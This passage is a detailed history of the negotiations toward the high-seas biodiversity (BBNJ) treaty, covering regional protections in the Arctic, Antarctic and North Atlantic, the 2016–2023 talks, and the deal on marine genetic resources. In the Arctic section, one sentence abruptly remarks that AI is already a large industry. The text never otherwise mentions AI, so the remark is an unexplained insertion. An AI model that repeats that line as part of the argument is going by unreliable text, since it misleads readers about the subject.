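By the working group's ninth and last meeting, in January 2015, some opponents of a new treaty had changed position. Norway had said in 2006 that existing law was sufficient if states applied it fully. In 2012 it was willing to discuss a new agreement, and by 2015 it supported one. Iceland would accept a treaty that left out fisheries. According to Earth Negotiations Bulletin's *9th Meeting of the BBNJ Working Group* (2015), Canada, Japan, South Korea, Russia and the United States remained "unconvinced". Canada had shown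 some interest in 2006, so not every shift was toward a treaty.

Under the consensus rule, the five only had to refrain from objecting to the terms, and they had reasons not to hold out. Druel and colleagues had pointed out that supporters could open negotiations by a majority vote in the Assembly. An outvoted minority would have had less say over the mandate. South Africa had warned that the biodiversity convention might take up the subject if the Assembly did not, but this was a weaker threat than a vote because most governments wanted the convention to limit itself to scientific advice.

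Talks on the final Friday ran late, and delegates adopted the recommendations at about 2.30 on Saturday morning, with conditions that reflected several of the objections.

| Objection | Who pressed it | What the recommendations provided |
|---|---|---|
| A new treaty would weaken fisheries bodies and other existing institutions | Japan, Iceland and Russia; Australia and New Zealand also wanted a safeguard | The process "should not undermine" existing agreements and bodies |
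| Nobody had proved that the law had gaps | The United States, Russia, Japan, Canada and Iceland | No mention of a legal gap, and no finding that a treaty was feasible, only that states had considered the question |
| A treaty conference would be premature | The United States and Russia | A Preparatory Committee first, with a later decision on whether to call the conference |
| Joining the talks might imply acceptance of UNCLOS | Venezuela | No change in the legal status of states outside UNCLOS |

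The not-undermine rule came partly from the treaty's supporters. In 2006 the EU offered an agreement that would respect the mandates of existing bodies, and in 2012 it reassured fishing states that the agreement would "not regulate what is already regulated". In their draft for the 2015 meeting, the co-chairs went further and proposed that the treaty "recognize, respect and complement" those mandates. The G77 tried to delete similar language, arguing that the Preparatory Committee should settle such matters. Eight states objected to the deletion, including Mexico, Australia and New Zealand, which all favoured a treaty.

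New Zealand then suggested a duty to recognise and respect existing bodies, and Japan added that the negotiations should not undermine existing legal frameworks. Australia combined the three verbs. But a state that promised to respect other agreements might appear to accept ones it had never joined. Delegates solved this problem by keeping only "not undermine" and applying the condition to the negotiating process, not to states.

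The phrase suited both sides because nobody defined it. A fishing state could take it to mean that the new treaty would stay out of fisheries, while a conservation-minded state could argue that stricter protection would support a fisheries body's work. The phrase's meaning later became a central dispute over the rules on protected areas. Iceland and Russia had wanted fisheries excluded by name but did not get this.

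Supporters' most important gain was that all states agreed for the first time that the result should be legally binding. Japan had wanted to keep open the possibility of non-binding guidelines, which more states might accept. In return, the G77 and the EU gave up a fixed date for a treaty conference. Russia had argued that the talks should be "result-bound and not time-bound".

In June 2015, within the Rio+20 deadline, the General Assembly acted on the recommendations and decided to develop a binding agreement on the four subjects of the 2011 package. It set up the Preparatory Committee to begin work in 2016. According to Bodansky, the resolution's not-undermine condition applied to both the new agreement and the process of making it. The Assembly gave itself until the end of its 72nd session, in September 2018, to decide whether to call the conference that would write the treaty.

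## Partial protections adopted while the talks went on, 2004–2021

While the Working Group debated whether a treaty was necessary, some of the same governments were protecting parts of the high seas through narrower forums, mostly with measures that covered one region or one activity. Together, these measures are the best test of the sceptics' claim that existing bodies were enough.

### Closing seamounts to trawlers

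In 2004 governments and conservationists worried most about bottom trawling, in which a ship drags a heavy net across the seabed. Conservation groups and some governments wanted the General Assembly to call a halt to it throughout the high seas. Fishing states, notably Iceland, refused, and in December 2006 the Assembly adopted a compromise, resolution 61/105. The resolution called on regional fisheries bodies to assess, by the end of 2008, whether bottom fishing would seriously damage vulnerable ecosystems such as cold-water corals and, if so, to prevent the damage or close the area. In areas with no fisheries body, flag states were to apply the same standard to their own ships or stop authorising them to fish on the bottom.

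The resolution was only a recommendation, but fisheries bodies can make binding rules for their members, and they now had a deadline and knew that the Assembly would review their progress. The Northwest Atlantic Fisheries Organization (NAFO), which has about a dozen members, closed four groups of seamounts to bottom fishing in 2007, according to *Navigating the BBNJ Treaty* by Freestone, Sapsford and Vousden. The date suggests that NAFO had begun the work before the Assembly acted. The North-East Atlantic Fisheries Commission followed in 2009 with closures along the Mid-Atlantic Ridge.

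The NAFO closures had a large exception that let a ship trawl a "closed" seamount if it followed the rules for exploratory fishing and NAFO approved its impact assessment. Members also disagreed about midwater trawls, which fish above the seabed but can touch it. NAFO ended the exception only in 2015, when it also banned the attachments that let midwater gear damage the bottom. The full closure was due to expire at the end of 2020, but NAFO later extended it to 2026.

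For Lost City, which lies south of both organisations' waters, the resolution offered only its appeal to flag states.

### Protected areas in two oceans

A trawling closure stops only the damage from trawling, while a marine protected area can in principle limit every harmful activity at a site, but only if the body that creates it has power over those activities.

OSPAR, the North-East Atlantic commission, does not have that power. Its ministers designated six high-seas protected areas in September 2010, and the World Resources Institute's *What Can Existing Marine Protected Areas Teach Us* (2026) counts 11 today. Only two of these lie wholly beyond national jurisdiction, because coastal states claim the seabed under the others. OSPAR has 16 members, including the European Union. It can decide by a three-quarters majority when unanimity fails, but under the OSPAR Convention a decision binds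 only members that voted for it and did not then opt out.

OSPAR also has no mandate over fishing or shipping, so it relies on the region's fisheries commission to restrict trawlers. The commission's 2009 closures largely overlap with OSPAR's areas and keep most trawlers out of them. Expeditions from Britain, the United States and Russia have monitored the Charlie-Gibbs areas on the Mid-Atlantic Ridge, but few have gone to the Milne seamounts farther west.

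In the Southern Ocean, the Commission for the Conservation of Antarctic Marine Living Resources (CCAMLR) can both regulate fishing and create protected areas. Its measures bind all 27 members, including the European Union. In 2009 it created the world's first high-seas protected area, south of the South Orkney Islands, and promised a network of such areas, aiming to complete it by 2012. It missed that date because Russia and other members held up the proposals.

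On 28 October 2016, members of the Commission for the Conservation of Antarctic Marine Living Resources agreed to protect 1.55 million square kilometres of the Ross Sea, then the largest marine protected area in the world, according to the Antarctic Ocean Alliance's *Major Victory for Protection of the Southern Ocean*. To reach agreement, they accepted a 35-year limit and zones where some fishing continues. New Zealand does much of the monitoring and sends its own patrols.

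CCAMLR has created no protected area since. The Pew Charitable Trusts' *Efforts to Expand Southern Ocean Protections Stall at CCAMLR* (2021) listed three blocked proposals, for East Antarctica, the Weddell Sea and the Antarctic Peninsula, covering some 3.8 million square kilometres. *CCAMLR fails to establish a new marine protected area in Antarctica* (Heath, 2026) reported that the October 2026 meeting was the tenth in a row to end without a new area. CCAMLR decides by consensus, and China and Russia have raised most of the objections. Mongabay's *Antarctic conservation summit closes with stalemate on MPAs, krill fishing rules* (2025) describes one group of members pressing for the Peninsula area, which Chile and Argentina first proposed in 2017, and a partly overlapping group more interested in raising catches of krill, the small crustaceans that penguins and whales eat.

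After a decade of blocking other countries' reserves, China proposed one itself in 2026, though *China's Antarctic marine protected area has a Soviet name* (Walters, 2026) links the proposal to a Chinese attempt to rewrite the conservation rules along lines Russia had pushed. Eco News' *The Tide Is Turning* (2026), a campaign group's statement, reports that key members will meet before the 2027 session to work on the Peninsula area and new krill rules. Campaigners have an incentive to sound hopeful between meetings, and CCAMLR has come close to agreement before without reaching it.

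### The Sargasso Sea, one body at a time

Protection was harder still where no regional body had a general mandate. The Sargasso Sea surrounds Bermuda and is bounded by ocean currents rather than coasts. Its mats of floating seaweed shelter young turtles and fish, and it is the only known spawning ground of the European and American eels. The Seabed Authority has powers over mining there, and the IMO has powers over shipping. An Atlantic commission manages the tuna, and NAFO covers other fish in only a small part of the north, but no body is responsible for the ecosystem as a whole.

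The government of Bermuda took up the cause in 2010 with a group of supporters called the Sargasso Sea Alliance. They published a scientific case in 2011, and in 2012 the parties to the Convention on Biological Diversity recognised the area as ecologically or biologically significant, the label that Lost City later received. In 2014 five governments signed the voluntary Hamilton Declaration. Ten have now signed, six of them sovereign states and the rest territories such as Bermuda. Under the declaration, Bermuda set up the Sargasso Sea Commission, a small group of scientists and other experts with no power to make rules.

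The Commission had to persuade others to act, and each request needed a government that belonged to the body in question.

- On seamounts, the United States and the European Union asked NAFO in 2012 to consider protection. The complete closure of 2015 was the result.
- For more than a decade the Commission's scientists have contributed papers to the tuna commission's ecosystem committee, at first as members of Bermuda's delegation. The two commissions signed a cooperation agreement in 2024.
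- Monaco proposed the European eel for listing under the convention on migratory species in 2014. In 2020 that convention's parties called for an action plan.
- On shipping, the Commission and the IMO held a workshop in 2023 on whether the IMO could designate a "particularly sensitive sea area" on the high seas.

Freestone and his co-authors write that the seamount closure is the only legally binding conservation measure directly attributable to this work. Freestone is the Commission's executive secretary and has reason to claim more, which makes the statement more credible. The closure protects the seabed in the part of the sea that NAFO covers, but does little for the seaweed, turtles and eels near the surface.

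### The Arctic agreement that came before the fishing

The central Arctic Ocean differed from the waters discussed so far because governments acted before ships were at work there. Its high seas cover a single area of about 2.8 million square kilometres, roughly the size of the Mediterranean, surrounded by the waters of the United States, Canada, Russia, Norway and Greenland (part of the Kingdom of Denmark). Ice had always kept fishing fleets out, but in the summer of 2012 about 40 per cent of the area was briefly open water.

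American officials had a nearby example of what uncontrolled fishing could do. It had depleted the pollock in the "Donut Hole", a pocket of high seas in the Bering Sea, before a 1994 treaty stopped it, according to Anchorage Daily News' *5 nations sign declaration to protect Arctic donut hole from unregulated fishing* (2015). In 2008 the US Congress called for an Arctic fisheries treaty. Officials from the five Arctic coastal states discussed fish stocks in Oslo in June 2010, and in 2012 more than 2,000 scientists signed a letter asking governments to delay fishing until the ecosystem was understood.

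The Moscow Times' *Russia, US agree to a fishing ban in Arctic* (2015) reports that tensions over Ukraine delayed even this five-government declaration by more than a year. The five signed it on 16 July 2015 as a non-binding political commitment, which had no effect on the distant-water fleets most likely to arrive. They then invited China, Japan, South Korea, Iceland and the European Union to join wider talks, which opened in Washington that December. All ten concluded a binding text on 30 November 2017 and signed it in Greenland on 3 October 2018. It entered into force on 25 June 2021, after China became the last to ratify it.

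According to Fisheries and Oceans Canada's *Agreement to prevent unregulated high seas fisheries in the central Arctic Ocean*, a party may let its ships fish there commercially only under rules from a fisheries body that meets international standards, or under interim rules that the parties adopt together. The parties also had to set up a joint research programme within two years to find out whether the area might ever support a sustainable fishery. The agreement lasts 16 years, until 2037, and then renews for five years at a time unless a party objects.

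The Arctic parties take decisions of substance by consensus, as CCAMLR's members do, but deadlock keeps Arctic waters closed to fishing, whereas CCAMLR's waters stay open under the existing rules. The Arctic parties were due to adopt rules for exploratory fishing, meaning small catches to test whether a fishery is viable, by June 2024. They missed that deadline, and Inuit Circumpolar Council (2026) describes delegates still working on the rules in Tokyo in February 2026. No party may authorise exploratory fishing until the rules exist, so the delay has not harmed the ecosystem. In 2037 deadlock will stop favouring protection, because a single objection can then end the agreement.

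The agreement is often held up as fast, but only part of the process was.

| Stage | Central Arctic agreement | BBNJ Agreement |
|---|---|---|
| First official talks to start of work on a treaty | June 2010 to December 2015, 5½ years | February 2006 to early 2016, 10 years |
| Negotiating the text | December 2015 to November 2017, 2 years | 2016 to June 2023, 7 years |
| Agreed text to entry into force | November 2017 to June 2021, over 3½ years | June 2023 to January 2026, just over 2½ years |

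The last stage was slower in the Arctic because all ten signatories had to ratify, whereas the BBNJ Agreement needed any 60 states.

The negotiation itself was quick mainly because nobody had a fishery to lose. In 2015, experts thought the area probably held no commercial fish stocks. David Balton, the American diplomat who chaired the talks, said in the Pew Charitable Trusts' *Science-Based Accord to Protect Arctic Ocean* that there was no "countervailing pressure" to start fishing. The Southern Ocean supports this explanation. CCAMLR also deals with one region, has a permanent staff and has had detailed proposals before it for years, yet its members have been deadlocked since 2016. The most obvious difference is that some of them already fish there. AI is already a large industry, so it no longer has the Arctic's advantage of being regulated before anyone had a business to protect.

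It also helped that the United States wrote a draft treaty a month before the ten parties first met. Molenaar, in *The December 2015 Washington Meeting on High Seas Fishing*, notes that several delegations arrived without authority to negotiate anything, but the agenda gave them most of two days to discuss the American text. The BBNJ treaty conference held two sessions without a draft treaty.

The small number of participants also made agreement easier. In 2014 the five coastal states had decided to invite only five others, reasoning that only these ten had a "real interest" in the fishery. Molenaar suggests that Taiwan and Ukraine might have disagreed. Because the high seas are open to all states, critics could object that a small group was deciding for everyone. The agreement makes modest provision for outsiders. Parties may invite other states with a real interest to join, and must take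 lawful steps to deter ships from non-party states from undermining the agreement.

Each side also got something it wanted. Coastal states protected the fish in their own waters from fleets just outside them. China, Japan, South Korea and the EU gained an equal place in an Arctic treaty and a seat at any later talks on opening the fishery, and the 16-year limit meant they did not permanently give up their claim to fish there. In *This Arctic fishing treaty has kept Russia, China, and the US working*, Balton (2026) is defending his own work, but the meetings he points to are on record. The parties have met every year since 2022 with Russian experts present, although the invasion of Ukraine disrupted most other Arctic cooperation.

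It is harder to tell how much fishing the agreement has prevented, because there are few fish worth catching and fleets might have stayed away anyway. The agreement will be properly tested only if cod or other valuable fish move north while it is in force.

### How much of the high seas, and at what cost

According to the World Resources Institute, marine protected areas covered 1.6 per cent of the high seas as of February 2026. The figure usually cited during most of the negotiations was about 1 per cent. In 2022 governments set a target of protecting 30 per cent of the whole ocean by 2030.

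The protected 1.6 per cent of the high seas comes to some 3.8 million square kilometres, if the high seas cover about 65 per cent of the ocean, as the institute estimates. The Ross Sea accounts for roughly two-fifths of that area. Adopting the three Antarctic proposals stalled in 2021 would have roughly doubled the total. Counting the central Arctic would add another 1.2 per cent of the high seas, but the agreement there restricts only fishing. The figures also overstate the protection, since parts of the Ross Sea are open to fishing and OSPAR depends on other bodies.

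The partial measures may have limited harm while the treaty was being negotiated and built up experience useful for carrying it out. The case that they limited harm is strongest in the Ross Sea and potentially in the Arctic. It is weaker for the NAFO seamounts, where exploratory trawling remained legal for eight years after the first closures. As for experience, the Sargasso Sea team has prepared an ecosystem study and started on a management plan, both of which the BBNJ Agreement requires of anyone proposing a protected area. Zhang (2026), in *Implementing the BBNJ Agreement*, expects the knowledge and habits of fisheries bodies to shape how the parties apply the treaty to fishing. That forecast draws on legal texts, negotiation summaries and expert consultations, and was made before the parties had taken any decisions.

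Such measures may instead have relieved the pressure for a general rule, and the G77 had resisted interim measures in the Working Group for fear of this. But the limits of regional protection seem to have made the EU keener on a treaty. Its members secured their first OSPAR areas on the high seas in September 2010, and nine months later it joined the G77 in proposing the package deal. Greenpeace's *Antarctic Protected Areas Failure Proves Urgent Need For Global Oceans Treaty* also used CCAMLR's deadlock in 2022 as an argument for finishing the UN negotiations. The 2006 resolution is more likely to have relieved pressure, since it replaced the proposed trawling moratorium and let sceptics argue that fisheries bodies were dealing with the most urgent threat. But the genetic resources dispute would have held up the treaty anyway.

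The complaint that outsiders remained free is legally correct. The BBNJ Agreement will reduce the problem without ending it, since, as Freestone and colleagues note, it assures protected areas of recognition only from its own parties. In the Southern Ocean, though, members rather than outsiders stopped the network from growing, using their vetoes to keep an area more than twice the size of the Ross Sea reserve unprotected.

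## Negotiating the text, 2016–2023

In 2016, a Preparatory Committee began meeting in New York to recommend elements of a treaty, as the General Assembly had ordered the year before. The Assembly would then decide whether to call a negotiating conference. Five states, including the United States and Russia, had entered the process unconvinced that a treaty was needed.

### Forty days of preparation

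The committee met four times, for ten working days each. The first session opened on 28 March 2016, nine months after the Assembly's decision, and delegates dealt with procedure and began on the treaty's scope (IISD, 2016). A year later, at the third session, delegations were still setting out their visions for the "backbone" of an agreement (IISD, 2017). They did not have to produce recommendations until the fourth session, in July 2017.

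The committee produced two lists, one of elements on which most delegations agreed and one of the main points on which they did not, and added that neither reflected consensus. In its July report, IISD (2017) explains that the drafters used "would" for points of agreement and "could" for the rest. The treaty "would" aim to ensure the conservation and sustainable use of marine life and "would" apply in a way that did not undermine existing bodies. It "could" deal with sovereign immunity (the exemption of warships and other state vessels).

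The committee spent its last day on whether to recommend a treaty conference at all. Some delegations wanted to leave that entirely to the Assembly. Earth Negotiations Bulletin (2017) recorded regional groups still consulting at 7.25 pm. The full meeting resumed at 8.59 and adopted the recommendations eleven minutes later. The committee asked the Assembly to decide "as soon as possible" whether to call a conference, a compromise between the sceptics and the majority, who had wanted a stronger recommendation.

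Bodansky calls the committee's progress modest. This was partly because the Assembly had asked for elements of a draft text, not the text itself. But forty days of meetings had produced an annotated list of topics whose main headings delegates had already agreed on in 2011.

### A conference without a draft

The Assembly called the conference on 24 December 2017, nine months before its own deadline. The United Nations' *Report of the intergovernmental conference on an international legally binding instrument* (2023) lists four planned sessions of ten working days each, one in late 2018, two in 2019 and the last in the first half of 2020. That schedule was ambitious for a package of four subjects; the conference that wrote UNCLOS had needed eleven sessions.

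At a three-day organisational meeting in April 2018, delegates elected Rena Lee as president, a post she held until the negotiations ended. According to Earth Negotiations Bulletin's *Summary report, 20 February* (2023), she was to prepare a short paper identifying areas for discussion, but it could not contain treaty text or count as the "zero draft", the UN's term for a first full draft. Decisions on how to prepare the zero draft would need consensus, so any state could hold it back.

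For the first session, in September 2018, Lee therefore circulated a set of questions called an "aid to discussions". Delegates clarified their positions and asked her for a document closer to a treaty text. For the second, in March and April 2019, she produced an "aid to negotiations" with alternative wordings under each of the four headings. Delegates agreed on a few general points, such as the need for coherence with other bodies, but mostly elaborated positions they already held. At the end of the session, several delegations asked for treaty text without options.

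Lee issued the zero draft on 17 May 2019. By then, delegates had met for 63 days since March 2016, including the committee's sessions, without a treaty text to work from.

The most likely reason for the restriction is that whoever writes the first draft decides which proposals stay in the text. States that doubted the need for a treaty had the most to lose from an early draft, and China and Russia later objected when Lee narrowed the options. Waiting was also defensible, because a president who drafts before she knows where governments will compromise may produce a text they reject outright. But a veteran of the talks, quoted in Earth Negotiations Bulletin's *Summary report, 15–26 August 2022* (2022), blamed the slow pace on the early conference sessions and on delays in entering "negotiating mode".

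The third session, in August 2019, supports the veteran's view. Observers whom Bodansky quotes found that the draft "substantially changed the tenor, pace, and detail of interventions". The conference had previously taken up the four subjects one after another, but delegates now split into parallel meetings called "informal informals", one for each part of the package, without interpretation. Because the draft and the parallel meetings came together, it is hard to say how much each contributed to the improvement, though the parallel talks would have had little to work on without a text.

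### The pandemic and the online talks

The fourth session was due to meet in the first half of 2020, but the Assembly postponed it twice because of COVID-19. It opened on 7 March 2022, more than thirty months after the third had closed.

Two kinds of online talks partly filled the gap. From September 2020 to February 2022, delegations exchanged views on the most contentious parts of the draft on a UN discussion platform. Lee told them that the exchange was meant to clarify positions, not replace negotiation. Separately, the High Seas Treaty Dialogue brought officials together with outside experts in informal online meetings. Gina Torry of the International Center for Dialogue and Peacebuilding led it, with support from Belgium, Monaco, Costa Rica and the High Seas Alliance, a coalition of more than fifty non-governmental organisations and the IUCN.

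The benefits of the online dialogue are difficult to measure. Bodansky describes a better tone when delegates finally met again but only limited progress on the text, and he cites research that found the dialogue's usefulness uncertain. In March 2022, however, delegations submitted their own treaty language for the first time, often jointly, and the online contacts may have helped them prepare these joint proposals. Health rules hindered the talks by limiting each delegation to two people in the room and excluding almost all observers.

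The fourth session was the last under the conference's original mandate, and it ended with "still a great distance to go", in one description that Bodansky quotes. The pandemic therefore probably delayed the treaty by close to the full two years. If the fourth session had met on time in 2020, it would almost certainly have needed further sessions after it, and the pandemic delayed those too.

### August 2022

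The fifth session opened on 15 August 2022, and many delegates expected it to be the last. At a UN ocean conference in June, governments had called for a treaty by the end of the year, which was also the fortieth anniversary year of UNCLOS.

Lee also used what Bodansky calls the "homework group" model. When an informal meeting got stuck on an article, she sent a few delegates away to write a compromise and bring it back. She then added the results to a new draft. Tiller, Mendenhall and colleagues, in *Shake it Off* (2023), count three versions of the treaty text in the two weeks. The number of provisions with alternative wordings fell from 29 to 10. Iceland's delegate said the session had achieved more than the previous decade.

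The homework groups worked best on technical matters, such as the steps in an impact assessment. For the hardest subjects, Lee moved to closed "president's consultations", where she offered her own package compromises. Some participants said the privacy allowed franker talk about possible trades. Others objected that states, not the president, should write the compromises.

That complaint came into the open on the last evening, when China told the full meeting that Lee's paper on three outstanding issues did not represent consensus and that her latest draft should be treated with caution as a basis for negotiation. Russia agreed, adding that small delegations could not keep up with the growing number of groups, so the groups' texts could not count as agreed. China and Russia were defending their own positions, but other states shared some of the concern. Nicaragua asked for fewer small groups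 and for all six official languages to be used throughout.

Lee suspended the session at 11.15 pm without a treaty. Several delegations blamed a lack of time, and the Maldives said so outright. Time seems to have been only part of the reason. Delegates still disagreed about money from genetic resources, the powers of the future COP and who would decide on risky activities, all of which had been in dispute since the start of the conference. But one participant pointed out that even if everyone had accepted Lee's package, turning it into finished articles would have taken further long negotiations. Ten working days were too few to reach a political bargain and draft the text, and the conference was doing both in 2022 partly because it had not started drafting until 2019.

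Campaigners called the meeting a failure, while IDDRI reported that many negotiators left New York convinced that agreement was near. Suspending the session instead of closing it helped to prove the negotiators right. A suspended session keeps its president, facilitators, rules and papers, so delegates could not easily reopen what the small groups had settled. They agreed to continue "as if from a long weekend", a phrase that circulated at the time. The Assembly still had to authorise the new dates, and states disagreed about which draft to resume from, with some preferring the version of 21 August to the later one. But the text before delegates in February 2023 included most of the small groups' work.

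### The thirty-six hours

The resumed session opened on 20 February 2023 with more than 400 people attending. Delegates spent the first week commenting on the draft, and Lee issued an updated text over the weekend. In the second week she asked them to remove the remaining alternatives, which was difficult because so many articles depended on one another. For example, a state that might accept a voting rule for protected areas would not say so until it knew what it would get on genetic resources.

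After nine days of talks, many contested articles were still open. On Friday 3 March, the scheduled last day, the heads of delegation joined the president's consultations. At 5 pm Lee reported that a solution on genetic resources was "in sight". Earth Negotiations Bulletin (2023) noted that she halted the parallel work on remaining wording at 9.10 that evening so the consultations could continue, and that delegates were still waiting at 1.15 the next morning. Bodansky writes that the negotiations were close to collapse and that some delegates flew home without knowing the outcome.

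Early on Saturday the negotiators settled genetic resources and finance together. Through the day they settled the other articles that those two subjects had held up. At 9.25 pm Lee opened the closing meeting and announced, "The ship has reached the shore." The consultations had lasted about 36 hours.

The negotiators finished in such haste that nobody circulated a final text before the closing meeting, and the public saw one only about 24 hours later. Russia complained of unofficial deadlines and exhausting conditions, and reserved the right to propose changes once it had studied the text. Nicaragua also reserved its position. In response, the conference agreed that a working group would edit and translate the text but would not reopen its substance.

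The working methods had put small delegations at a disadvantage throughout. For *Pathways of scientific input into intergovernmental negotiations*, Tessnow-von Wysocki and Vadrot (2024) interviewed 70 participants and observed the sessions. A state delegate told them in March 2023 that anyone without a very large delegation found it "near impossible" to engage with the whole text. Parallel groups favoured governments that could send a specialist to each. The old method of taking each subject in turn had treated delegations more equally but had made little progress toward a treaty. Large delegations also had difficulties, because most of them changed personnel over the years and newcomers repeated arguments that their predecessors had already had.

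### Contested waters

One of the last disputes had little to do with biodiversity. Some governments feared that others might use the treaty to support or challenge territorial or maritime claims. Bodansky gives China's claims in the South China Sea as the example.

Protected areas made the problem of disputed waters acute. Because the parties can create them only beyond national jurisdiction, designating one in waters that a state claims would imply that the claim was invalid. Refusing to designate one because the waters belonged to a state could imply that the state's claim was valid. The draft already had a general clause protecting all sides' claims in August 2022, but Bodansky lists disputed territories among the new issues that emerged at the resumed session, and Earth Negotiations Bulletin reports lengthy talks on them there.

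To keep the treaty out of sovereignty disputes, the negotiators repeated the same rule in several articles. Under Article 6, nobody may rely on the treaty to assert or deny a claim to sovereignty or jurisdiction. Article 18 repeats this for protected areas, and Article 60 for dispute settlement. Article 47 also bars the COP from asking the International Tribunal for the Law of the Sea for an advisory opinion that would involve a dispute over such a claim.

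Article 18 also provides that the COP "shall not consider for decision" certain proposals involving these waters. Lee read into the record an agreed understanding that the parties may look at such a proposal but may not decide on it. The provision allowed states with maritime claims to accept the treaty, but it limits conservation, because a government may be able to prevent the parties from making decisions about a stretch of sea by claiming it.

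### Adoption, with Russia standing apart

The editing group met on four days in April and May 2023 and circulated the final text in all six languages on 16 June. The conference adopted it on 19 June, eight years to the day after the Assembly decided to develop a treaty. The Arabic version of Article 7(b), on the common heritage of humankind, still needed one correction.

Russia then dissociated itself from the consensus, meaning that it let the decision pass but recorded its disagreement. According to Earth Negotiations Bulletin's *Summary report, 19–20 June 2023* (2023), Russia argued that the treaty would make existing organisations, including fisheries bodies, subordinate, and that regional bodies understood their local ecosystems better than a global one could. It expected politics to drive the choice of protected areas, thought the funding far too small for the task and objected that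 the text favoured conservation over legitimate use. It called the treaty unacceptable and said it was not considering joining.

Russia also said that the parties could take any decision by a simple vote, which is wrong because most matters of substance require a two-thirds majority. The objection about money was sounder. Earth Negotiations Bulletin cites an estimate that protecting 30 per cent of the high seas could cost up to about $7 billion to set up and more than $1 billion a year to run.

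Russia could have asked for a vote but said it refrained out of respect for the many developing countries that believed in the treaty. It would very probably have lost. By not calling a vote, it kept the consensus formally intact while avoiding any appearance of consent. The next day the conference stopped for nearly two and a half hours to argue over where in its report to put the Russian statement. The statement went into a footnote marked as setting no precedent, and the Caribbean states protested even the footnote. Venezuela joined the consensus but said this did not change its position on UNCLOS.

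### Where the time went

The session dates in Earth Negotiations Bulletin's reports add up to 147 formal meeting days between February 2006 and June 2023, including the extra Saturday. The Working Group met for 41 of those days, the Preparatory Committee for 40 and the conference for 66. That is about 29 working weeks in 17 years and four months, or roughly 3 per cent of the weekdays. The count understates the effort because it leaves out other weekend work, the editing group, the online talks and everything governments did at home.

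The eight years from the decision to develop a treaty to its adoption divide as follows.

| Period | Length in months | Meeting days | Main use of the time |
|---|---|---|---|
| June 2015 to March 2016 | 9 | 0 | Waiting for the Preparatory Committee to open |
| March 2016 to July 2017 | 16 | 40 | Discussing elements of a treaty |
| July 2017 to September 2018 | 13½ | 3 | Deciding to call the conference and scheduling it |
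| September 2018 to May 2019 | 8½ | 20 | Conference sessions without a draft |
| May to August 2019 | 3½ | 10 | First talks on a text |
| August 2019 to March 2022 | 30 | 0 | Pandemic, about 24 months, and a normal interval between sessions |
| March 2022 to March 2023 | 12 | 31 | Bargaining over the text |
| March to June 2023 | 3½ | 2 | Editing, translation and adoption |

The UN calendar is the clearest cause of delay in the two waiting periods, which took up more than 22 months and contained three days of meetings. Sessions during the conference were also about half a year apart. Governments needed some of that time to study proposals and change their negotiators' instructions, but the gaps were also partly due to money. The Pacific small island states said that attending the August 2022 session had cost them nearly $250,000, and the UN's fund for delegates from developing countries then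 held only $280,000. More frequent sessions would have shut out some of the states the treaty was meant to help.

Late drafting delayed the negotiations by at least the eight and a half months between the opening of the conference and the zero draft. Starting to write as soon as the Preparatory Committee finished could have saved nearly 22 months, but most of that period overlaps with the wait for the conference, so the two delays cannot be added. The late draft was not purely a procedural mistake, because states had chosen in April 2018 to make it depend on consensus.

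The pandemic caused most of the delay from outside events, about two years. Russia invaded Ukraine less than two weeks before the fourth session, but the conference still finished within about a year.

Disagreement accounts for most of the remaining time and is the largest cause of delay over the whole history. States spent more than ten and a half of the 18 years and seven months between the Assembly's first mandate and the treaty's adoption disputing whether to develop a binding text at all.

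Delegates needed four sessions with a draft to finish the treaty, in August 2019, March 2022, August 2022 and February 2023. Had they started with a draft in September 2018, four sessions at the conference's pre-pandemic pace would have ended around March 2020, almost exactly when the Assembly had scheduled. This estimate is optimistic, because it assumes that delegates learned nothing from the two sessions without a draft and that governments would have been as ready to compromise in 2020 as they were three years later. Starting with a draft also would not have shortened the nearly fourteen years between the 2004 mandate and the opening of the conference.

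## The bargains on genetic resources, impact assessment and money

In the first days of March 2023 the negotiators dealt with disputes that some delegations had carried on since 2006. They met halfway on a few, left several for the future COP, and wrote nothing about patents. How they handled a dispute often decided which side gained.

### Who profits from marine genes

The old dispute between common heritage and freedom of the high seas was also about collection rules and money. Some developing countries wanted a permit system for collecting genetic material, and most wanted a share of any commercial profits. Several developed states opposed any rules on collection, and some rejected sharing money at all. Sharing samples, data and training was much less contentious.

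The conference settled the common heritage question last. At a panel later that month, recorded in *Reaching Beyond the Limits of National Jurisdiction* by Milano, Lee and colleagues, Lucia Solano, who negotiated for Colombia, said the G77's 134 states and their opponents had kept restating their positions until the last day, when both sides accepted that neither would persuade the other. Carbon Brief's *What does the ‘High Seas Treaty’ mean for climate change and biodiversity?* (2023) lists the EU, Russia, Iceland, Australia, Japan and the Holy See among those that wanted common heritage out of the text. Article 7 includes it as a principle "which is set out in the Convention", meaning UNCLOS, and then lists freedom of marine scientific research and the other freedoms of the high seas.

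The qualifying phrase refers to UNCLOS, whose meaning was already in dispute. Bodansky reads the phrase as a guard against any inference that marine life itself is common heritage. But Lydia Slobodian of Georgetown Law thought it unclear how far UNCLOS applies the principle to living things, according to *Analysing the Biodiversity Beyond National Jurisdiction Treaty*, a panel report from the British Institute of International and Comparative Law (BIICL). Each side can therefore cite Article 7 for its own position.

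By then the negotiators had settled the rules on collection and payment. This order fits Bodansky's explanation that states can rarely compromise on a principle but can often agree on specific rules if they leave the principle aside.

In 2003 a company could have taken microbes from Lost City, an Atlantic vent field, without telling anyone. Under Article 12, the party responsible must ensure that the clearing-house mechanism, a public online platform, receives notice six months before collection or as early as possible. The notice gives the purpose, place, methods, ship and sponsors, and any opportunities for scientists from developing countries. The platform issues a "batch identifier", a code that marks the samples as coming from beyond national waters. A second notice is due after the cruise. If a laboratory later uses the material, the platform must receive information on publications,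 patents and sales. No international body can refuse the expedition, though the collectors must show "due regard" for other states' interests.

Siva Thambisetty, an intellectual property scholar who advised the G77, told Carbon Brief that the identifier was a "key gain" because some countries had suggested early on that certain genetic material could not be traced. Marcel Jaspars of the University of Aberdeen told the BIICL panel that scientists themselves had proposed mandatory electronic notification. An exclusivity period was also discussed, but the final text does not include one.

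Genetic resources are harder to trace once a laboratory has turned a sample into data. A company can work from a published gene sequence without handling the organism, so a treaty limited to samples would have missed much of the possible commercial use. The Nagoya Protocol does not cover sequence data, and the United States and several other countries strongly opposed including it in the new treaty. But in December 2022 the parties to the Convention on Biological Diversity decided to develop a benefit-sharing system for such data, and Bodansky thinks this made it inevitable that the BBNJ Agreement would cover the data too. Article 10 does so. It also covers the use of samples and sequences obtained before the treaty took effect, unless a party opts out in writing when it joins.

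The treaty has no mechanism for tracking where a genetic sequence in a database came from. Scientists had argued that tracking would make research almost impossible. Without tracking, though, the parties would find it difficult to charge a royalty on a particular product.

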